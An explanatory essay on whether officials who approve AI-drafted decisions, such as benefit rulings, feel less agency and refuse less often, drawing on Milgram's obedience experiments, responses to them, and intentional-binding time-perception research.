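# Reduced sense of agency under automation and under orders

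## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. A person who flips a switch and sees the room light up usually has it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it closely since about 2000, and some of their work suggests that people have a weaker sense of agency over an outcome when a machine has done most of the work, or when somebody has told them what to do. Public agencies have begun to adopt an arrangement somewhat like both, in which an AI system prepares a decision and a person approves it. The older research does not by itself settle whether approving has the same effect on people, or whether the effect makes them less likely to say no.

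### An official presses "approve"

An official in a benefits agency might open a case that an AI system has already processed. The system has gone through the claimant's file, found that the claimant no longer meets one condition of the benefit, selected an outcome and written the letter that ends the payments. The screen shows the letter above two buttons, "approve" and "reject". The official reads the letter, perhaps opens the file, and presses "approve", and the payments stop. Nobody instructed the official to approve this draft, rejecting it brings no penalty, and the payments would have continued if the official had pressed "reject".

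Real systems come close to this. In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce a Google-run tool for unemployment benefit appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool reviews the hearing evidence, checks it against state law and issues a ruling, which a human referee must sign off. Officials estimated that the tool takes about five minutes and the human check another 10 to 30, while a ruling without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explained when the plan first became public that the tool can recommend that the agency approve, deny or modify a claim. The Nevada referee is better placed than the official in the example, having conducted the hearing. The referee can also edit the draft and send feedback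 on it, as described in the Fordham IPLJ law-journal article *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024).

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool that recommends which immigration action staff might consider next in a case, and staff either accept or reject the recommendation. According to a ministry statement reproduced by the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, accepting means the action is appropriate and rejecting means it is not. An acceptance is therefore supposed to express a view on the merits of the case, rather than just acknowledge that somebody has seen it.

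Approval is authorising an action that someone or something else has selected and prepared. It is narrower than "using AI at work". For example, Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reported in late 2026 that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia had paid for software that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. These flags don't come with a response already selected, so a caseworker who follows one up still has to work out what to do. Approval also differs from watching over a machine that acts unless somebody stops it, because nothing happens unless the official authorises it.

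### Feeling and judgement

In the encyclopedia entry *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026), one of the field's founders, distinguishes the experience of agency from both the facts about who did what and a person's beliefs about those facts. The experience can be wrong. People sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes act without feeling that the outcome has much to do with them.

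Most researchers divide the sense of agency into two levels. One, the feeling of agency, is immediate and unreflective. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls it a "background buzz of control". People hardly notice it while things go as expected. It tends to come to their attention when an action goes wrong, as Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) note in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, drawing on earlier work. Because people cannot easily report such a faint feeling, researchers usually infer it from indirect measures, especially intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

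The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer, given afterwards, to whether they caused or controlled an outcome. Researchers measure it with a rating scale or a yes-or-no question. The judgement draws on the feeling of agency, but according to *The experience of agency*, a theoretical paper on the origins of both, it also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms, so the two can differ. Moore gives the example of a person alone in a room whose action has an effect they did not expect. The surprise weighs against a feeling of agency, but the person still concludes "that was me" because nobody else was there to have done it.

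(Usage is not uniform. Haggard keeps the phrase "sense of agency" for the experience and treats the judgement as something a person builds on top of it, whereas Moore and Didion and colleagues count both as parts of the sense of agency. The wider usage does no harm so long as one specifies, for each result, which part the researchers measured.)

People can feel agency over their own movements or over events in the world, and Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, criticize most studies for neglecting the difference. In the benefits office that difference is large. The official has no doubt about who moved the finger, so the question is how much agency the official feels over what happens to a stranger's bank account a week later. Haggard notes that people constantly make small movements to achieve distant goals, such as clicking a button on a travel website to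 arrange a trip abroad, and that few experiments have studied the experience of agency over such distant outcomes.

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) distinguishes agency over the outcome and over the action from agency over the decision, which comes before any movement. Agency over the decision is the experience of having originated an intention and committed oneself to it. The distinction fits the approving official rather well, because the official pressed the button but the intention to end this person's benefit formed elsewhere. According to Kong, researchers have almost never measured agency over the decision, and at least one definition in use would exclude the official's case entirely. That definition, which Didion and colleagues cite from research on human-computer interaction, requires an intentional action by an individual with a motor target, and so excludes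 recommender systems and many autonomous systems.

### Responsibility and control

A responsibility rating is a person's own report of how responsible they felt. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) had participants answer the question "How responsible did you feel for the outcomes of your action?" on a line running from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". Such a rating can't be assumed to measure agency, because the same person can give different answers to questions about authorship, control and responsibility. The paper gives the example of someone on an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows they are causing the wobble but feels little control over it. Frith (2014), in *Action, agency and responsibility*, traces felt responsibility to the perceived link between action and outcome and to the thought that one could have chosen another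 action. If Frith is right, an order could lower a responsibility rating through that thought alone ("I had no choice") without changing the feeling of agency. Ratings may also be distorted because people report whatever they think the situation calls for.

Other people assign legal and moral responsibility. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the employment agency's own description of its appeals tool, states that referees keep "full authority and accountability" for the final decision in every case. That statement assigns a duty, and it would be just as true of a referee who felt like a rubber stamp. Fordham IPLJ quotes a rule that a Nevada district court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own, so a draft the referee approves carries the same legal weight as a judgement the referee made unaided. Caspar and colleagues note that most legal systems hold healthy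 adults responsible by default for what their actions bring about, and a defence based only on how little control the person felt remains controversial. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes soldiers as having both a legal duty to follow orders and a legal duty to disobey illegal ones. A soldier can breach the second duty regardless of how the order affected the soldier's experience.

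Actual causal control depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Felt control is a poor guide to it. Moore mentions that people still press the buttons at many New York pedestrian crossings, though the buttons no longer affect the lights, and that a group of St. Louis cab drivers threw dice hard when they wanted a high number and gently when they wanted a low one.

A small change to the example shows that all of these can vary separately. Suppose a software fault has disconnected the official's buttons from the rest of the system, and every letter goes out at five o'clock regardless. The official, not knowing this, presses "approve", sees the case vanish from the screen, and has whatever feeling of agency the press normally brings. Asked that evening, the official sincerely answers "yes, I ended that benefit", but is mistaken, because the official had no causal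 control. If the fault is then repaired and the official approves two hundred drafts in a day, the press does end the benefit. Yet the official may barely feel it, may agree when asked that "I approved it, so I suppose I did it", and may give a low rating on a responsibility scale, while being fully accountable under the agency's rules. All of this can be true at once, and a researcher who measured only one of these things would learn little about the others.

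### What the experiments mean by coercion

Much of the research on orders uses the word "coercion", and a reader who takes it in its ordinary sense will misread the results. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The standard example is a robber who demands your money or your life. Someone coerced in this sense into damaging property is normally less blameworthy, or not blameworthy at all.

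The experimental meaning is much milder. In the procedure of Caspar and colleagues, a voice tells the participant whether to give another volunteer a mildly painful electric shock. The shock and no-shock buttons both work on every trial, whatever the instruction. Participants are not threatened, and those who ignore an order to shock forgo five pence. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) uses the word in the same way for volunteers who take commands from another volunteer. A plainer name for this arrangement is the ordered condition, as opposed to the free-choice condition, in which participants pick the action themselves.

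There is some case for the experimenters' use of the word "coercion". Kiener describes looser philosophical accounts, including one on which a person coerces another by using a large difference in power to narrow their options, and an experimenter has some power of that kind. But Kiener also warns that what counts as coercion in one context may not count in another. A threat to break someone's window unless they commit a murder wrongfully interferes with that person, but it does almost nothing to excuse the murder. Experiments that find that "coercion" changes the sense of agency have tested the effect of instructions, so they don't show how people experience acting under threat, let alone that people who follow instructions deserve less blame.

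The approving official is under neither kind of pressure. If a manager told the official to pass every draft, that would be similar to an ordered condition. If the manager threatened to fire the official for rejecting drafts, that would be coercion in the everyday sense.

### Four claims in one

The worry about the approving official is that people who click through an AI's drafts stop feeling that the decisions are theirs, and so they stop refusing. It contains four claims.

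1. Automation weakens the sense of agency.
2. Orders weaken the sense of agency.
3. Approving an AI's proposal weakens it in the same way.
4. A weaker sense of agency makes refusal less likely.

Automation and orders could each reduce the sense of agency even if the other does not, because they remove different things. When an autopilot turns the plane, the pilot makes no movement that produces the turn. A person under orders makes every movement and can predict the result, but has not chosen the action. If the sense of agency came entirely from the match between a person's motor commands and their results, automation would reduce it and orders would not. If it came entirely from having chosen, orders would reduce it greatly, but someone who picked a destination and let a machine drive would lose none of it.

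Approval resembles both automation and acting under orders. The machine has done nearly all the work, as in automation, and the official performs the last step of a plan that came from elsewhere, as under orders. But the official can stop the process, and nobody has said to go ahead. A draft on a screen might affect the official like an instruction, or it might equally be like a memo from a junior colleague, which a senior person can sign while feeling entirely in charge. Experiments on autopilots or commands can't show which. Kong predicts, as a hypothesis for others to test, that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of having originated a decision but leave measures tied to the outcome unchanged. If so, an experiment that measured only the link between the button press and its effect would miss the change.

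The claim about refusal is different because it concerns the effect of an experience on behaviour. Even if researchers found that orders weaken the sense of agency and that people rarely refuse orders, the weakening might not explain the obedience. People might comply out of deference or embarrassment, while the order separately weakens their sense of agency. Supporting the claim requires evidence that refusals change when the sense of agency changes and the order or proposal stays the same. Timing is also a problem. The official decides to approve before pressing the button, while the usual measures capture an experience of the press and what came after it. For that experience to influence the decision, the official would have to anticipate the weak feeling or carry it over from earlier cases. Caspar and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that a worker whose manager has told them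 to neglect safety rules may take greater risks if they feel less agency. Moore, writing about automation in 2016, described even a link between sense of agency and performance as "not yet established".

Low refusal rates don't show a reduced sense of agency either, because other factors can produce them without changing how officials experience the decision. Home Office staff must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool. That alone could keep rejections down. Nevada's contract with Google requires that state workers judge the tool's rulings correct nine times out of ten, and a referee who believes that figure has good reason to approve most drafts. Haste would also reduce rejections.

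Even good evidence for all four claims might not support a single conclusion if one study assessed "sense of agency" with an indirect measure of feeling and the next used a responsibility rating. Kong notes that direct and indirect measures often do not correlate.

The oldest part of the argument is the link between a change in how people experience their actions and their failure to refuse. Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist who began his obedience experiments in 1961, attributed the behavior he saw to an "agentic state", in which people come to see themselves as the instrument of someone else's wishes.

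## Milgram's agentic state and the dispute over it, from 1961

Milgram ran the experiments behind his account of the agentic state from August 1961 to May 1962, mostly at Yale University, and published the full account in 1974. He varied how close participants were to the harm and whether an experimenter was beside them, so the results can be compared across these conditions. His evidence was how many people stopped, what they said during and after the session, and how some of them divided responsibility afterwards. He did not measure the sense of agency in the way later researchers do.

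### The procedure and its variations

Participants answered an advertisement for a study of memory and learning that paid $4 for an hour, plus 50 cents for travel. Each met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and another apparent volunteer, an amiable accountant who was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that role. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The participant then tested the learner on pairs of words and, for every wrong answer, pressed a switch on a shock generator, going one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, though each participant had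 been given a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused after the fourth, the session ended. Milgram counted people as obedient only if they went all the way to 450 volts.

In pilot sessions the learner made no sound and almost everyone gave the highest shock, so Milgram added protests. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram reported that 26 of 40 participants gave the highest shock. In the version that researchers usually treat as the baseline, participants could hear the learner through the wall. The learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and was screaming by 270, but 25 of 40 participants still gave the highest shock.

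There were 23 conditions in all, of which Milgram described 18 in his book. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the count for each one against his handwritten data sheets. These are the conditions that bear most on authorship:

| What happened in the condition | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner heard from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
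| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |
| Participant reads the words, a peer presses the switch | 37 of 40 |

People most readily cite the last row as evidence that a smaller part in an act makes it easier to go along. The peer at the switch was another of Milgram's confederates. Participants who took the subsidiary role said afterwards that he was responsible, and Milgram, in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), thought they were too little implicated to feel much strain. He may be right, but the change of role also changed what refusing meant. These participants weren't told to hurt anybody, and to refuse they had to interrupt a colleague by no longer reading out words. They may have carried on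 because reading words seemed less wrong, without any change in how far they felt they had caused the shocks.

Obedience fell to 16 of 40 participants and then to 12 as the victim was brought closer, though the participant's causal role changed little. The experimenter gave the same orders, and the participant's action still delivered the shock. Perhaps people felt more strongly that they were causing the suffering when they could see it. They may equally have found the sight and the physical struggle unbearable.

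Obedience also fell when the experimenter left, and some participants then gave weaker shocks than they reported to him. When participants chose the level themselves, the average shock was between the third and fourth of the 30 switches. Milgram used this result to argue that his experiment had not merely given people an excuse to release their aggression. It is good evidence for that claim but weaker evidence about authorship, because removing the order also removed the main reason to give a strong shock.

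Nick Haslam and colleagues tried to separate these influences by pooling 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 percent went to 450 volts. With other features held constant, people were much less likely to go to 450 volts when nobody directed them to raise the shocks, and more likely when somebody else pressed the switch. Features of the experimenter's side and of the learner's side had about equal predictive power, so an explanation based only on authority leaves out about half of what predicted obedience. Only one condition had somebody else press the switch, so the analysis couldn't establish why this had an effect.

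Kilham and Mann (1974) made a more direct comparison in Australia. Some participants relayed the experimenter's orders to another person, while others received the relayed orders and gave the shocks. About 54 percent of those relaying orders obeyed to the end, against 28 percent of those giving shocks. Defenders of Milgram count this among the best evidence for the agentic state, which is slightly odd because both groups were under the experimenter's authority. If seeing oneself as an instrument were the whole explanation, the two roles should have produced similar obedience. The gap fits better with another claim in Milgram's theory, that distance from the harm reduces strain.

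### What Milgram meant by the agentic state

Milgram argued that groups with a hierarchy can do things that uncoordinated individuals can't, and that a hierarchy works only if its members give up some control over themselves. He thought evolution had therefore equipped people to function in two ways. People acting alone check their impulses against their conscience, but once they join a hierarchy, they stop applying that check to orders from above. Milgram called this second condition the agentic state and the passage into it the agentic shift.

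For the shift to occur, a person must perceive someone as a legitimate authority, meaning whoever seems to be in charge in that setting, and must see themselves as subject to that authority. Someone watching a parade doesn't turn left when the colonel shouts "left face". Milgram thought it important that his participants had entered voluntarily, because this gave them a sense of obligation that someone obeying at gunpoint would lack. The orders must also make some sense given the authority's function, so a captain can send a soldier into danger but can't order him to embrace his girlfriend.

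Milgram argued that people in the agentic state pay close attention to the authority and little to the victim, and that they accept the authority's definition of the situation. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but no longer feel responsible for what the job involves. He called this loss of responsibility the most far-reaching consequence of the shift to this state.

Milgram argued that several forces keep people in the agentic state. Each shock is only slightly stronger than the last, so stopping at any point means admitting that the earlier ones were wrong too. Walking out also breaks a promise to help and amounts to telling the experimenter, to his face, that he is unfit for his role. Milgram suggested that readers who find this trivial should try addressing a revered professor by first name. He also wrote that anxiety builds as people come close to disobeying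 and almost vanishes once they have done so.

Milgram argued that strain works against these binding factors. Strain comes from the learner's cries, the participant's own values and the fear of retaliation, among other things. People can reduce it without disobeying, for instance by looking away, pressing the switch as briefly as possible or complaining while they carry on. If B stands for the binding factors, s for strain and r for whatever relieves it, a person obeys when B is greater than s − r and disobeys when it is smaller.

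Milgram offered no way to measure any of these quantities apart from the behaviour they were supposed to explain, which makes the theory hard to refute. On his account, someone who obeys calmly has shifted completely, someone who obeys while sweating and trembling, as many did, has shifted only in part, and someone who disobeys had too much strain for the shift to hold. Milgram did, however, distinguish the agentic state from obedience itself. He described it as a readiness that can exist before anyone gives an order, so in principle a researcher could look for it separately.

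Milgram wrote that obedient people no longer see themselves as the "efficient cause" of their actions, which sounds like a claim about the judgement of agency. But most of his evidence concerns where the decision came from. A typical answer in his interviews was "I wouldn't have done it by myself", which a person can say truthfully while knowing that they pressed the switch and feeling every press. Since 2016 researchers have tested Milgram's proposed shift with time estimates, partly because people who have done harm may report little agency to escape blame, as Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) point out in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*.

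### How participants divided the responsibility

Milgram asked some participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had defied the experimenter gave themselves about 48 percent, the experimenter 39 and the learner 13. Those who had obeyed to the end gave themselves about 36 percent, the experimenter 38 and the learner 25.

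Obedient participants accepted less responsibility than defiant ones and assigned more to the learner, while both groups assigned practically the same share to the experimenter. The theory predicts that obedient participants would shift responsibility to the experimenter. Their answers look more like blaming the victim, which Milgram also saw in the sessions and interpreted as a way to relieve strain.

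In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), who defend the agentic state, warn against relying on these figures. Participants gave them after the experiment, when some may already have begun to blame themselves. While giving the shocks, with the experimenter prodding them, they may have thought him far more responsible than they said later. This is a fair point, but it also means defenders can't use the figures as support.

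Even a large difference between the responsibility ratings of obedient and defiant participants would not show that losing responsibility made people obey. Participants gave their ratings after they knew what they had done, and the obedient ones had more to excuse, so obeying could have lowered their ratings. A third factor, such as a low opinion of the learner or a belief that the experimenter knew the shocks were safe, could have caused both the obedience and the low ratings. The two groups were also answering about different events, because defiant participants had stopped the shocks and obedient ones had not.

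One exchange in Milgram's book took place closer to the time of the decision. A participant who had reached 375 volts and could no longer get an answer from the learner asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and the man went on to 450 volts. Milgram reports that such assurances visibly reduced strain. The exchange suggests that responsibility was on people's minds during the session. But the man had already pressed 25 switches without the assurance, and nobody knows whether he would have stopped if the experimenter had refused to give it.

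### Engaged followership

The main rival explanation, "engaged followership", comes from Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of the pooled analysis). They argue that people who obey believe in what they are helping to do, rather than having surrendered their will. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), Reicher, Haslam and Smith draw on historical work suggesting that people who carry out tyranny often identify with their leaders and use initiative to further the leaders' goals. They argue that Milgram's participants likewise continued when they identified with the experimenter and with science, and stopped when they identified more with the learner.

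They gave descriptions of Milgram's conditions to social psychologists and students, who estimated how far a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Across 15 conditions, obedience tended to be higher where the raters estimated more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they estimated more with the learner. This is suggestive, but the raters were guessing about people who had taken part 50 years earlier, and many social psychologists would have known which conditions produced the most obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski add that for one of the conditions with the highest obedience, the experts estimated that participants identified more with the learner than with the experimenter. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants follow the side they identify with more, although the correlation across conditions remains.

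Critics of Milgram draw a second argument from the prods. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to a shared project, whereas the fourth prod, "You have no other choice", is a plain order. The milder prods often worked and the order never did, which the critics say would be strange if participants were in a state of readiness to take orders. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority is often effectively a command, and that the fourth prod contradicted an assurance that participants could leave. The prods are also hard to compare because the experimenter used the fourth only after the other three had failed, so the people who heard it were those already most determined to stop.

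Later direct tests have given engaged followership little support. Grzyb and Dolinski describe a 2025 experiment by Grzyb and others that presented the memory task to some participants as a purely commercial marketing test. These participants obeyed as often as those who thought they were serving science. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar asked 70 people in Belgium how strongly they identified with an experimenter who had ordered them to give another volunteer real, mildly painful shocks. People who identified strongly refused about as often as those who identified weakly. The study had enough participants to detect a large difference but could have missed a modest one.

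Le and Caspar also identify a disagreement that matters more for the sense of agency than obedience rates do. Two accounts of why people obey an authority they identify with can predict the same action but opposite experiences of it. Milgram's theory suggests that identifying with the authority makes it easier to hand over responsibility, so people who identify more should feel less agency and less responsibility when they obey. On the other account, these people have made the authority's goal their own, so they should feel more of both.

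Others doubt that either account is needed to explain much of what Milgram saw. Russell and Künstler (2024), whose work Grzyb and Dolinski summarise, think many participants continued mainly because they dreaded a confrontation. In conditions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, an average of about 55 percent of participants went to the end, compared with 11 percent in conditions where it didn't. Milgram had already listed this dread among his binding factors. A person could feel it strongly, and obey because of it, while retaining a full sense of agency.

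Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment shows how hard it is to produce evidence that favours the agentic state over other explanations. They reasoned that people who had first taught the learner would feel more responsible for his mistakes, and so would be less willing to punish him for them. For ethical reasons, the experiment, with Polish participants, went only as far as the tenth switch, at 150 volts. Nine of the 40 participants who had taught the learner refused, compared with four of the 40 who had only tested him, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenter had to prod the teaching group more, but the researchers didn't ask anyone how responsible they felt. Those participants might have been more reluctant simply because they had come to like the learner after working with him for eight minutes.

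### Did participants believe in the shocks?

All of these explanations assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. In a questionnaire about a year later, three-quarters said they had believed the shocks were painful, and about a fifth said they had seriously doubted it. Milgram argued that the doubters made little difference to the results. In the baseline condition, 58 percent of the believers obeyed, compared with 62.5 percent of all participants. He also cited a replication by David Rosenhan, in which interviewers pressed participants on whether they had seen through the experiment. Independent judges decided that 60 percent had fully accepted it as real, and 85 percent of those obeyed.

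Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) published an analysis from the Yale archives that Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata had made and Milgram had left out. In 18 of 23 conditions, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. If doubt made people more willing to continue, the obedience rates overstate how many would knowingly torture a stranger. Doubt would also explain some low responsibility ratings without a shift into the agentic state, since people who think nobody is suffering have little to feel responsible for.

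Milgram's reply to this kind of finding was that people who obeyed may have persuaded themselves afterwards that the shocks were fake. That is possible, and the same problem of timing affects his responsibility figures. Participants' sweating, trembling and nervous laughter during the sessions also make it unlikely that most of them saw through the deception. On balance, the archive evidence is a reason to believe that obedience rates were lower than Milgram reported, though nobody can now determine by how much. Even so, a substantial number of people thought the shocks were real and gave them anyway.

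A more recent study of the recordings raises a different problem. Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded 136 taped sessions from four conditions, checking whether participants followed the whole memory-test procedure as well as whether they gave the shocks. Participants who kept giving shocks often failed to follow the full procedure. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), some read the next question over the learner's protests, so that he was bound to fail and receive another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the supposedly scientific setting had broken down, leaving unauthorised violence.

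This is difficult to explain by engaged followership, because people devoted to a memory experiment would presumably try not to ruin it. It doesn't fit Milgram's account well either, since he described participants as absorbed in the technical side of the task and anxious to perform it competently. However, he also noticed people reading loudly to drown out the learner, and explained it as a way to avoid hearing the pain. The tapes may contain many examples of this. The recorded behavior is also what one would expect from people who badly wanted the hour to be over and had worked out that the experimenter cared only that they pressed the switches.

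### What each account predicts about approval

For Milgram, a command has two parts, a description of the action and an insistence that somebody carry it out. A draft with an "approve" button gives the official in the benefits office only the description, and no experimenter is there to insist. But Milgram also held that people can be in the agentic state before anyone commands them. If officials treat the drafts as what management wants, and see their own job as processing them, his theory predicts that they will feel answerable to management for processing them properly, feel hardly responsible for the claimants' losses, and reject few drafts. If they regard the system as a junior assistant, there is no authority above them in the exchange, and the theory gives no reason to expect a shift into the agentic state.

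Milgram's claim about distance implies that an official who approves a letter should feel little strain, because the claimant is out of sight and the click is easy. The same would be true of an official who had written the letter unaided, so this part of the theory predicts nothing special about approval. The result that 37 of 40 people continued when a peer pressed the switch does not transfer directly either, because those people did the preparatory work and left the final act to somebody else, whereas the approving official performs only the final act.

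Engaged followership predicts that officials will approve drafts when they share the purpose behind them, such as ending payments to people who no longer qualify, and will feel that the decisions are their own. It also predicts that they will reject a draft that seems to defeat that purpose or that harms a claimant with whom they identify. If fear of confrontation explains most of what Milgram saw, rejections should be common unless a manager will ask about each one, because pressing "reject" otherwise embarrasses nobody.

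A high approval rate among loyal staff would fit both Milgram's theory and engaged followership. Asking the staff how responsible they feel for the outcome could help to separate the two. Milgram would expect those who most readily accept the agency's authority to feel least responsible, while Reicher and Haslam would expect those most committed to its goals to feel most responsible.

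## Measuring the sense of agency by time perception, from 2002

Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, asked participants to estimate the time between a keypress and a tone because they wanted a measure that depended less on how participants wished to appear. People who have done harm have a reason to play down their part in it, and an official who has caught a fraud has a reason to take the credit, but most people wouldn't know whether answering 400 or 450 milliseconds made them look better.

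Time judgements also vary by degrees. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) count this as an advantage over asking "was it you or not?" A graded measure suits people who work with machines, because they are often partly in control. Using time judgements as a measure assumes that they track the sense of agency, which some researchers have disputed since 2009.

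### A clock, a keypress and a tone

In the 1880s, the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had people watch a moving pointer and report where it stood when they heard a click. A century later, the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet used a similar clock to ask people when they became aware of intending to move. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) used this method to measure when people thought they had acted and when they thought the result had occurred.

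Nine participants watched a hand sweep round a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds. The face had ordinary minute marks, so one "minute" lasted about 43 milliseconds. In the voluntary condition, participants pressed a key whenever they liked, though not at a position they had picked in advance. The hand kept turning for another 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before they typed in where it had been when they pressed. The judgement error is the reported position minus the true one, converted into milliseconds. A positive error means the person placed the event too late.

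Everyone makes errors on this task, even with a single event, so the researchers first measured how large they were. In separate blocks of 40 trials, participants judged four events that occurred alone:

- their own keypress
- a tone
- a twitch of the hand, which the researchers triggered with a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement
- the click of the same magnetic device over another part of the brain, where it caused no twitch

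In other blocks, a tone followed the keypress, twitch or click after 250 milliseconds, and participants judged when either the first event or the tone occurred. The twitch was informative because the hand moved and a tone followed, much as with a keypress, but the participant had not intended to move.

These are the average errors, in milliseconds:

| First event | First event alone | First event, tone follows | Tone alone | Tone after first event |
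|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | +6 | +21 | +15 | −31 |
| Triggered twitch | +83 | +56 | +15 | +46 |
| Click without twitch | +32 | +25 | +15 | +7 |

For the keypress, the perceived time of the action shifted 15 milliseconds later (21 − 6), towards the tone. The perceived time of the tone shifted 46 milliseconds earlier (−31 − 15 = −46), towards the keypress. Together, these shifts make 61 milliseconds of binding, so a true gap of 250 milliseconds became a perceived gap of 189.

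The twitch produced the opposite pattern. Participants perceived it 27 milliseconds earlier and its tone 31 milliseconds later, which lengthened the perceived gap by 58 milliseconds to 308. With the click, both events seemed earlier by nearly the same amount and the gap hardly changed, so the mere presence of a second event can't explain the binding. Haggard and colleagues named the effect intentional binding and suggested that a specific brain process links intended actions to their effects.

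Nine people is a small sample for such a large conclusion. The difference between the three patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but individual judgements varied widely, with standard deviations of 57 to 89 milliseconds. The method needs averages over many trials, so it can't measure how much agency a person felt over a particular press.

The result for the twitch also depends heavily on the baselines. Without subtracting them, the perceived gap between twitch and tone is 240 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the true gap. Subtracting them raises it to 308, because people judged a twitch with no tone to occur 83 milliseconds later than it did. Subtracting that lag is reasonable, but it assumes that people notice a twitch just as slowly when a tone follows.

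In a second experiment, 12 students pressed a key and judged only the time of the tone, which came 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone shifted earlier by 97 milliseconds at the shortest delay, 35 at the middle one and 11 at the longest. When the delays varied unpredictably, it shifted 32 milliseconds earlier at the shortest delay and slightly later at the other two. So binding was strongest when the tone came soon and people knew when to expect it. The 97-millisecond shift was about twice the tone's shift at the same delay in the first experiment. There is evidently no standard amount of binding, so comparing figures from different experiments is of little use.

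The effect of delay makes it hard to apply these findings to the benefits office, where the payment stops days after the click. Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, report that other researchers, using different procedures, found binding at delays of up to four seconds, which is much longer than 650 milliseconds but still far short of days.

### Estimating the interval instead

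In most later studies of orders and automation, participants press a key, hear a tone and estimate how many milliseconds passed between the two, instead of using the clock. In the 2016 experiments by Caspar and colleagues, the true delay was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, in random order. Participants knew only that it would vary between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers told them to use the whole range and not to round, and excluded anyone whose estimates did not rise with the true delays.

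Here is how the calculation works for one participant, with invented numbers and a single trial at each delay:

| True delay (ms) | Free-choice estimate | Error | Ordered estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | −50 | 210 | +10 |
| 500 | 390 | −110 | 450 | −50 |
| 800 | 690 | −110 | 750 | −50 |
| Average | 410 | −90 | 470 | −30 |

The average error is 60 milliseconds higher in the ordered condition, and researchers interpret the longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. The raw averages, 470 and 410 milliseconds, also differ by 60 because both conditions contain the same delays. Many papers therefore report only the raw averages. Subtracting the actual delays matters when they differ between conditions.

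The zero point on this scale has no special meaning. This participant underestimated the interval in both conditions, which might reflect agency or a habit of guessing low. Only the difference between conditions is informative, but it also depends on how people use numbers. Someone who halved every estimate in the table would show a difference of 30 instead of 60, even if nothing else about them were different. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* therefore subtracts each participant's overall average from their estimates and divides by the standard deviation of those estimates. The two people in the example would then have identical scores.

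Interval estimates are practical because participants don't have to watch a clock, so they can look at an instrument panel or at the person they are about to shock. The clock also introduces error, because people tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, as Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) point out in *Decoding time from space*. Single-event baselines should remove much of that error, provided it stays the same from block to block.

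But interval estimates can't show whether the perceived time of the action shifted, that of the tone, or both. In the 2002 experiment the click and its tone both shifted earlier, so an interval estimate would have barely changed. An interval also needs two events, so there is no single-event baseline. Researchers can only compare one kind of action with another, such as a free keypress with one in which the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down. Finally, participants giving interval estimates judge how long something lasted, whereas those giving clock reports judge when it happened. If orders made people more bored or more tense, all durations might feel longer, regardless of any change in their sense of agency.

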